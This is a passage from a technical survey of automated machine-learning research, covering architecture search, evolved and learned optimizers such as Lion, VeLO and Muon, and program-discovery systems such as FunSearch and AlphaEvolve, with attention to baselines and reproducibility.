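The group ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run. Evolution improved fastest at first. By the end, it was about as accurate as reinforcement learning, and both were better than random search. Each run took about 3,150 GPU-days. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% on ImageNet at about NASNet-A's size. The researchers then enlarged it by hand to more than five times as many parameters, which raised its accuracy to 83.9%, a record at the time.

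### Making the search thousands of times cheaper

Most of this computing went into training networks whose weights the search then discarded. ENAS, by Pham and colleagues, keeps one large network that contains every candidate. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so the controller can score a new candidate without training it from scratch. The search for cells took less than half a day on one GPU.

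DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced, needs no controller. Each connection in the cell computes a weighted mixture of all the possible operations o:

output(x) = the sum over o of p_o × o(x), with p_o = exp(α_o) / the sum of exp(α) over all operations.

Because the mixture changes smoothly with the numbers α, the program can adjust them by gradient descent, as it does the network's weights. It alternates between updating the weights on training images and updating α on separate validation images. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares of the mixture. If a convolution has a share of 0.7 on a connection and two other operations have 0.2 and 0.1, only the convolution can remain. When Liu and colleagues instead adjusted α and the weights on the same data, the error rose from 2.76% to at least 3.56%, which was worse than random search.

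The table compares these networks on CIFAR-10. Cutout is a training trick that blanks out a random square of each image.

| Network | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters (millions) | Error | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC (human) | – | 25.6 | 3.46% | – |
| Shake-Shake, small (human) | – | 2.9 | 3.55% | – |
| Shake-Shake, large (human) | – | 26.2 | 2.86% | 2.56% |
| Zoph and Le | 17,000–22,000 | 37.4 | 3.65% | – |
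| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.2 | 3.34% | – |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 | – | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 4.6 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 | – | 2.76% |

The GPUs differed, so the compute figures are only roughly comparable, but within two years the search took thousands of times less compute while the error barely changed. The small Shake-Shake network, designed by humans, was already close to the searched networks, which are often praised for matching human designs with an eighth of the parameters. NASNet-A beat it by 0.14 points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images. Adding cutout improved NASNet-A by 0.76 points.

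### Random search as a control

Judging a search method requires comparing it with random choices from the same space. Early comparisons were weak. Pham and colleagues compared their cells with a single random pair, and Liu and colleagues tried 24 random designs. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. Their first version of random search used a form of successive halving to drop weak candidates early, so it could try over 700 image networks. Their second used shared weights, like ENAS, but picked candidates at random.

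| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search by Liu and colleagues | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

DARTS still did slightly better than random search with shared weights on images, but no longer on text. Even these differences are uncertain, because the results of random search varied with the random seed. With new seeds, its perplexity on text was worse, at 56.5, and its error on images averaged 2.92% over six runs. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from major conferences that had introduced new search methods, and none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

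In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues found that the designs produced by the leading methods they tested were, on average, no better than random ones. Part of the reason was weight sharing, which often ranked candidates very differently than full training did. A likely cause, according to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), is that weights shared by many architectures prevent any single one from performing at its best.

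A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), notes that random search does especially well in spaces people have engineered so that many designs are strong. It also cites work in which random search did poorly in large spaces. The controls therefore show only that search methods had little room to improve on random search in the spaces people had built for them, not that the methods are useless in general.

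### How much came from the training recipe and the search space

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends a second control, random sampling, which draws one design and uses it without trying any others. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, applied it to eight methods on five image datasets. They ran each method eight times, trained eight random designs from the same space in the same way, and calculated

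relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

The designs found by search were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.87% and the largest loss was 3.44%. On CIFAR-10, where developers had tuned most of the methods, the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

How a network was trained mattered much more. The researchers took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them with ten different recipes, which added tricks such as cutout, longer training and more filters. Accuracy differed by over 3 points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes. With the best recipe, one of the eight designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result.

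They then trained 214 random designs from the same space with the standard DARTS recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The DARTS paper had reported 97.24%. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately poor set lowered the average by only 0.18 percentage points, so the researchers credited the human-designed layout of the cells for most of the performance.

When all designs are this similar, chance can decide which one wins. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, and the rank correlation between the two results was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order. Changing the number of cells reordered almost as many pairs, which is a serious problem for any method that searches with small networks and then builds a large one.

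### EfficientNet and RegNet

Two later families of image networks divided the work between people and programs more deliberately. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced one of them, EfficientNet, in 2019. An automatic search found a small network, and people supplied a rule for enlarging it. Each step of the rule multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, the number of filters per layer by 1.1, and the width and height of the image by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the other two quantities, so each step multiplies it by about 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. The largest version reached about 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 66 million parameters, while an enlarged AmoebaNet had used 557 million to reach the same accuracy.

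The original search was only partly responsible for EfficientNet's performance. In 2021 Irwan Bello and colleagues returned to ResNet, a human design from 2015, and applied modern training methods and a better scaling rule. Their networks matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's AI chips.

For RegNet, Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook used random sampling to improve the search space rather than a single network. They trained 500 small networks drawn at random from a space, looked for patterns among the good ones, and narrowed the space to match. For instance, they found that good networks tend to widen roughly linearly from one layer to the next. After several rounds, they had cut the number of possible designs from about 10¹⁸ to about 10⁸. Networks from the final space were at least as accurate as EfficientNets under comparable training, and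 up to five times faster on GPUs. People could also understand and reuse the rules, which is rarely true of a cell found by a controller.

### Language models and the Transformer

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google designed the most important new architecture of these years, the Transformer, by hand. They published it in June 2017, a month before the NASNet paper. It replaces recurrence with attention, which lets each word draw information directly from every other word. Training the larger of their two main models took 28 GPU-days, excluding all the experiments that led to the Transformer. The NASNet search used 2,000 GPU-days on the same type of GPU.

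Searches for recurrent cells could not have found the Transformer. They combined functions such as tanh and sigmoid within a cell that reads text one word at a time, so their search space did not include attention. Once Transformers replaced recurrent networks, the cells these searches had found lost most of their practical value.

In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le created the Evolved Transformer by running an evolutionary search that started from the original Transformer design. Its advantage over the original was largest at the smallest size, about 7 million parameters, where it gained 0.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality.

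Primer, published by So and colleagues in 2021, had better results at scale. Its search could rearrange basic mathematical operations, and two simple changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU, a common activation function, and the other adds a small convolution to the attention step. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed a quarter of the training compute of a standard Transformer to reach the same quality. In a separate comparison at 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third of the compute of a model similar to GPT-3. So and colleagues reported that the savings grew with the compute budget within the range they tested.

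Modifications designed by people also often failed to carry over to other setups. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the Transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did help were minor or had been developed in that codebase. An improvement can therefore depend on the surrounding code and settings, and a search that uses only one setup can't detect this dependence.

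### What the field kept

Architecture search has been most useful for fitting a network to particular hardware. MnasNet, from Tan and colleagues in 2018, measured each candidate's speed on a phone and included it in the score. Its best network was 1.8 times faster than MobileNetV2, a leading human design, and half a percentage point more accurate on ImageNet. Nvidia applied the idea to a language model in 2024 with Puzzle, which chose more efficient replacements for parts of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The resulting model had 51 billion parameters, processed text about twice as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. A program can easily measure speed and repeat the search for each new chip, as with ATLAS and FFTW.

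A few small components also remained in use. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use Primer's squared ReLU. Llama and many other language models use SwiGLU, which people designed around the Swish activation function. Google researchers found Swish by automated search in 2017, but others had already proposed the same function without using search.

### Searches run by language models

Language models can write the code for a new architecture, so people no longer have to list the allowed operations in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASI-ARCH, a system of language-model agents that proposes designs, runs the experiments and analyses the results. The researchers applied it to linear attention, a form of attention in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. In 1,773 experiments, the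 system found 105 designs that the researchers describe as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, a human design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another human design.

This is a much wider search than choosing among 13 operations, and it produced more than minor variations in a cell. But people still chose linear attention as the area to search. The agents first tested designs on models of about 20 million parameters and checked the promising ones at 340 million, far below the size of commercial models. With so many candidates, some of the best scores will be partly due to luck.

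Genesys, the system in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), includes several model sizes in the score. It looks for the program B that maximises

F(B) = (1 / (M × K)) × the sum of Perf(B, Dᵢ, Sⱼ) over M tasks Dᵢ and K model sizes Sⱼ,

where Perf is the performance on one task at one size. To save computing, it tests many designs at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million. This guards against designs that work at only one size, but an average can hide the trend. Suppose one design beats the standard Transformer by 2 points at 14 million parameters and by nothing at 350 million, while another does the reverse. Both have the same average advantage, but the second is the better candidate for a large model.

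## Searching for training algorithms, 2016 to 2026

An optimizer is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. One that reaches the same quality in half as many steps can nearly halve the cost of training. Most optimizers are only a few lines of code, so they look like an easy target for automatic search.

### What an optimizer does

At each step, training measures the model's error, or loss, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient g, which indicates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight θ a little in the opposite direction:

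θ ← θ − η × g,

where η is the learning rate. If one weight has a gradient of 10 and another has 0.01, the first moves 1,000 times as far. A learning rate low enough for the first may leave the second almost unchanged.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

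θ ← θ − η × m / (√v + ε)

This leaves out a correction for the first few steps. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the gradients of 10 and 0.01 stay constant, m/√v is about 1 for both weights, so they move equally far. If a gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, m stays near 0 while v stays near 1, and the weight hardly moves.

AdamW, by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, updates weights as the Adam optimizer does and also shrinks each one slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. It became the standard optimizer for language models. Hutter had spent years building programs that tune solvers, but he and Loshchilov designed AdamW by hand.

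Researchers can automate this design work either by replacing the formula with a neural network that outputs the updates or by searching for a better formula.

### Neural networks as optimizers

In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM as the optimizer. As *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) explains, the LSTM handles each weight separately, so the same small network can train models of any size. But developers usually trained such optimizers on a few small tasks, and the results rarely carried over to large models.

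Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this with scale in *VeLO*. For each group of weights in the model, their optimizer VeLO uses an LSTM that takes in the loss, the recent gradients and the share of training completed, and sets up a tiny network to calculate the update for each weight. To train VeLO, the researchers made small random changes to its parameters, used each version to train models from start to finish, and moved the parameters toward versions that ended with a lower loss. The training tasks covered many kinds of networks, including other learned optimizers. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips).

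On all 83 small test tasks, VeLO learned faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on over 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task and VeLO had none.

The test tasks resembled the training tasks. VeLO did worse on models with more than roughly 500 million parameters or in runs longer than 200,000 steps. On image models, it matched or nearly matched Adam with settings that people had refined for over a year, but it did worse than Adam on the largest model, which had 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned human-designed optimizer.

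Rezk and colleagues then ran VeLO on four larger tasks from a public benchmark, against five standard optimizers with default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four, a task with molecular graphs. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, though VeLO did best on the validation images. VeLO also needed tuning. Users have to tell it how many steps the training will last, and it reached different training targets when given the full number than when given 75% of it. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the 4,000 TPU-months had been worthwhile.

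Four tasks is a small sample, and the results again depended on the baseline. Metz and colleagues, who compared VeLO with a tuned version of Adam, had found that it lost on only one of six larger benchmark tasks, a graph task. The more serious problem is that an optimizer this expensive pays off only if it speeds up a lot of expensive training, and VeLO performs worst on the models that are most expensive to train.

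### AutoML-Zero and Lion

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le introduced in 2020, searched for whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, with no built-in knowledge of neural networks. Evolution rediscovered small two-layer networks and how to train them by gradient descent. Programs that evolved later added other known techniques, such as averaging the weights over time. This showed that very little human knowledge has to go into the search space, but the tasks were tiny and the methods it found were decades old.

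In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search to finding a new optimizer. They started with AdamW written as a short program, and an evolutionary search inserted, deleted or changed one line at a time, using 45 mathematical functions. Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of what VeLO's training took, though the two may have used different types of chip.

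Random search had done almost as well as cleverer methods in architecture search, but it failed here. The best of over 2 million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though that search used four times as much computing. Good programs are rare in this space, whereas people had filled the architecture spaces with good designs.

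The harder problem was choosing a program that would work on real models, which can need over 10,000 times as much training. In many runs, the scores on the small tasks kept rising while performance on larger ones fell. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks and simplified the winner by hand. It contained an arcsine and other steps that turned out to be unnecessary. Its central step was m/√(m²), which equals 1 if m is positive and −1 if it is negative. The simplified rule, Lion, is

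c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η × (sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Every weight moves by the same amount apart from the decay, and only the direction depends on the gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, an average m of 0.2 and a new gradient of −1, c is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so the weight still moves in the direction its earlier gradients favoured. Lion stores one running average per weight and Adam stores two, which saves memory.

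Lion raised the accuracy of image models on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute needed for one kind of pretraining by up to a factor of five. Google also used it in a production model for search advertising. The gains were less consistent on language models, and the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant on some large datasets.

Later comparisons on language models were less favourable to Lion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned Lion and AdamW carefully and found that Lion was up to 5% slower in some settings and slightly faster in others, and that its disadvantage grew with model size. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models with the highest scores on one index and finds that every optimizer their developers disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, all of which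 were designed by people.

### Shampoo and Muon

Adam and Lion treat a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers. But the weights form a matrix W, which turns an input x into an output Wx, and two optimizers designed by people make use of this. Shampoo, from 2018, keeps running averages L and R of the matrix products GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, and updates the weights by

W ← W − η × L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

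Multiplying by L and R shrinks the directions in which the gradient has been large and enlarges the others. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that Shampoo's update is much simpler without the running averages. Any matrix G can be split into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, and the simplified update is UVᵀ, with all strengths equal to 1.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to the running average of the gradient. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Suppose the matrix is

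| 5.05 | 4.95 |
|---|---|
| 4.95 | 5.05 |

For this matrix, a gradient step changes the layer's output 100 times as much for the input (1, 1) as for (1, −1). Lion's signs are all positive, so its step does not change the output for (1, −1). UVᵀ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Muon changes the output by the same amount for both inputs.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AlgoPerf, a public contest in which 10 teams submitted 18 training algorithms. The organisers measured how long each algorithm took to reach a set quality on eight tasks, using the same hardware. In the main category, each algorithm had five tuning trials per task, with settings drawn from a range that its team had to fix in advance for all tasks. A version of Shampoo won this category, training about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW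 baseline, although it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks. In the category without outside tuning, a variant of AdamW won, training about 8% faster than its baseline.

Muon came out of a different kind of contest, in which hobbyists and researchers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record was 45 minutes in May 2024, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Mathematicians at the institute later improved one of Muon's components. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

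### Why speedups shrink

Papers on new optimizers have claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues retested ten of these optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the result. If AdamW needs 13 billion words of text to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, they count that as a speedup of 1.3.

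Much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon, all multiplied gradients by matrices.

The speedups also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's extra calculations can add as much as 10% to each step, so a 1.1-times speedup could almost disappear in practice. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

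This last prediction now looks too pessimistic. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules based on the size of the network. Muon, Shampoo and the related optimizer SOAP then stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage vanished quickly. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found that SOAP and Muon also beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of words of training text.

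Better optimizers can therefore keep their advantage at scale, but someone has to work out how their settings should change, because tuning a very large model directly costs too much. This is a serious obstacle for automatic search, which has to test thousands of candidates on small models. It is also one reason estimates of algorithmic progress in AI depend on the scale at which researchers measure it.

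### DiscoRL

The strongest counterexample to this pattern of disappointing machine-made training algorithms comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from rewards. Human-designed algorithms usually have the agent predict something specific, such as how much reward will follow an action, and use the prediction to improve its choices. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) examined whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as predicted reward.

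Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a much larger attempt at Google DeepMind. Each agent makes extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A separate network, the meta-network, looks at the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change both its predictions and its behaviour. The process repeats three steps:

1. Hundreds of agents learn in different environments, all using the same meta-network.
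2. The system measures how well the agents perform.
3. It calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents would perform better, and makes that change.

The search that produced the first version of the rule, Disco57, used 57 Atari games. The search for a second version, Disco103, added two more collections of environments. The rules beat or matched the best human-designed algorithms on several hard benchmarks, including environments not used in the search. They also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used to find them, whereas VeLO had failed to scale in this way. Some of the extra predictions turned out to forecast useful events, such as large rewards.

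The rule also performed well under a change its designers had not tested. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with the game Breakout in which the actions' effects switched partway through training. Agents using the Disco rule ended with an average score of 8.8, compared with 5.2 and 5.3 for the human-designed algorithms A2C and PPO. However, Atari Breakout was one of the games used to find the rule, so the environment was not entirely new.

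DiscoRL may have had more room for improvement than VeLO because it could change what an agent learns to predict, while an optimizer only changes how a model reaches a goal that people have set. More and harder environments also produced better rules, so additional computing was still useful. People chose those environments and designed the meta-network but did not have to supply the concepts the agents learned.

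Language models can search for reinforcement learning algorithms by rewriting code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) applied this to SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Across 17 tasks, the median improvement over the researchers' own version of SAC was 39.8%. The score for a simulated running cheetah more than doubled, from 302 to 647, while the score for a walking ant rose by 1.4%, much less than the variation between runs.

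### Optimizers found by language-model agents

In 2026 several groups had language-model agents improve on Muon. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four agents, one each to propose ideas, turn them into programs, test them and review the results. The agents wrote in a small language made of known optimizer components, so a compiler could reject invalid programs before any training. They could also propose small additions to the language when it seemed too limited.

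The best result, RS-MR, evens out the rows of Muon's matrix before calculating UVᵀ, then makes smaller changes to blocks of weights whose recent gradients disagree. On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, its loss was 0.57% lower than Muon's. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computing. At that rate, a 0.57% change in loss would correspond to a change of about 11% in computing.

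Some of this gain might disappear in a full training run. The test used about 3 billion tokens, or word fragments, less than a third of the usual amount for a model of this size, and Wen and colleagues found that optimizers' rankings can change later in training. The tuning may also have been uneven, since AdamW's loss was 12% higher than Muon's, a much larger gap than the speedups measured against well-tuned baselines would suggest.

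In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a more open question, whether Muon could make use of the memory it saves compared with AdamW. The agent worked for over 20 hours without help and ran more than 40 experiments on a model with 124 million parameters. It lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with Muon. About 3 points came from rescaling the matrix before calculating UVᵀ, much as RS-MR does, and about 2 came from adding weight decay, a standard technique that the agent's starting code had left out for Muon. The agent also found that several human papers had already proposed similar rescaling. It did competent research in a day, but much of the gain came from techniques that people already knew.

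The training contest that produced Muon allows a more direct comparison with people. One track fixes the model and the target loss, and contestants change the optimizer, its settings and the starting weights to reach the target in as few steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

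Prime Intellect later tested 18 models without internet access, so that they could not copy other contestants' solutions. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%, and most of the others closed much less. Better models clearly did better research here, but Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and all the successful techniques resembled published ones.

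## Discovering new heuristics with neural networks and language models, 2017 to 2026

To test an optimizer, researchers have to train a network with it, which is slow and gives noisy results. A solver heuristic can often be tested in seconds or minutes, and a proposed way of multiplying matrices can be checked exactly. Researchers could therefore try far more candidate heuristics and multiplication methods, first with neural networks and later with language models that write code.

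### Neural networks that guide solvers

An integer-programming solver must repeatedly choose which variable to split the problem on. The most thorough rule, strong branching, tests many candidates by solving both halves of each split with fractions allowed and measuring how much this tightens the limit on the best possible profit. Strong branching keeps the number of subproblems small, but the tests take so long that solvers use it sparingly.

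In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate strong branching using a fraction of the computation. They used a graph neural network, which represents a problem as points joined by links and passes information along the links. Each variable and each constraint had its own point. When the network replaced the branching rule of the open-source solver SCIP, the average solving time fell from 60 seconds to 42 on medium-sized set-covering problems and from 1,677 seconds to 1,490 on large ones.

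These times depended on a graphics processor. Prateek Gupta and colleagues found in 2020 that the network was not competitive on an ordinary processor. They designed a version that needs less computation because it runs the graph network only once, at the start of the search, and it reduced solving time by up to 26%. These gains are useful but resemble those from tuning. People have to train the network on each family of problems, and they still supply the rest of the solver.

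Other networks build solutions directly. In 2017 Elias Khalil, Hanjun Dai and colleagues trained one to make the choices in a greedy algorithm, which builds a solution step by step without revising earlier choices. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and colleagues reported that their graph network matched or beat existing solvers on several problems, including selecting as many points of a graph as possible with no two sharing a link.

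Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi answered in the same year with a simple greedy rule for this problem. The rule chooses the point with the fewest links, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats. On a chain of five points, A–B–C–D–E, it can choose A, delete B, choose C, delete D and choose E, which is the best possible answer. On random graphs, it found much better solutions than the network, and with a million points it was about 10,000 times faster.

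In 2022, Maximilian Böther and colleagues re-implemented a well-known tree search that used a graph network to decide where to look first. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, the search did about as well, because most of its strength came from classical techniques for shrinking the graph. As in architecture search, a simple control would have revealed this much earlier.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

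Google DeepMind had more success by turning inventing an algorithm into a game. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. The entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, so the saving repeats. Two 4 × 4 matrices take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and for large n × n matrices the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

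AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues published in 2022, plays a game that starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers describing the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the goal is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Every game that ends with zeros gives a correct algorithm, so the search cannot win with an incorrect one.

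AlphaTensor found an algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it did not beat 49 for this size, but it cut the number for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a conventional computer search to improve its result for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95.

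AlphaDev, from 2023, played a similar game in which the moves were single processor instructions. It looked for faster routines to sort three, four or five numbers, because larger sorting programs call such routines constantly. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. The developers of a standard C++ library adopted the new routines. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The programmer Cassio Neri soon published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers.

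### FunSearch and bin packing

A player in these games can only combine moves that people have defined, whereas a language model can write any code, including code that uses ideas from its training data. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind published in December 2023, combined a language model with evolutionary search.

One of their tests was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program has to put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The researchers wrote the packing program and left one function open, which scores every bin for the next item. It started as "best fit", the rule that picks the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch then repeated four steps:

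1. It picked high-scoring versions of the function from its archive and put them in the prompt, from worse to better.
2. The language model wrote a new version.
3. The evaluator ran the packing program with this version on a set of test problems, and rejected it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.
4. If the version passed, FunSearch stored it in the archive with its score.

The archive had several separate groups. FunSearch periodically emptied the worst ones and restarted them with a program from a better group, so that the search did not depend on a single line of descent.

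FunSearch's best functions avoid leaving small gaps. Suppose one bin has room for 4 more units and another has room for 7, and items of size 3, 4 and 4 arrive. Best fit puts the 3 into the first bin, leaving a gap of 1, and the first 4 into the second, leaving a gap of 3. The last item then needs a new bin. FunSearch's functions use the tightest bin only if the item fills it almost completely, so they would put the 3 into the second bin, and both 4s would then fit exactly.

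The table shows how many more bins each method used than the theoretical minimum. "First fit" uses the first bin with enough room.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items, standard benchmark | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items, standard benchmark | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, Weibull distribution | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items, Weibull distribution | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

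The gains carried over to much larger problems than those used in the search, but apparently not to different kinds of problems. In 2025 Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart tested bin-packing heuristics from FunSearch and similar systems on a wide range of benchmarks. Most did not generalise well, while the old simple rules did. FunSearch's rules are better seen as specialised for certain mixtures of item sizes, much like a solver that ParamILS has tuned for one use.

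FunSearch also produced a new mathematical result. In an eight-dimensional grid with three positions per dimension, it found 512 points of which no three lie on a line. The previous record was 496.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in May 2025, runs the same kind of loop on a larger scale. FunSearch changed one short function and needed around a million samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of hundreds of lines, uses stronger models, and needs only thousands of samples, so each test can take hours.

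AlphaEvolve found an algorithm for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Applying it repeatedly to blocks lowers the exponent for large matrices from 2.81 to 2.79. Methods with lower exponents already existed, so the result matters mostly as a record for this size. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

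Google also used AlphaEvolve to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Each machine has a fixed number of processor cores and a fixed amount of memory, and if jobs use up one, whatever is left of the other is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that scores how well a job suits a machine. The function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and had been in use for over a year when DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. It is simple enough for engineers to read, which was one reason Google chose it over a neural network trained for the same task.

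The result closest to AI improving AI is AlphaEvolve's speedup of kernels, the low-level programs that each run one operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made an important kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of the training time, since a 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about a fifth. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for the attention step of a Transformer about 32% faster.

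A 1% saving in training time is worth a lot of money at this scale, and the engineers got it in days instead of months. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and speeding up a kernel that takes 5% of the training time can never save more than that 5%.

Several groups have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the system in *CodeEvolve* (2025). *CodeEvolve* compares its system with the other two under equal budgets, but with AlphaEvolve only through published figures, because Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code.

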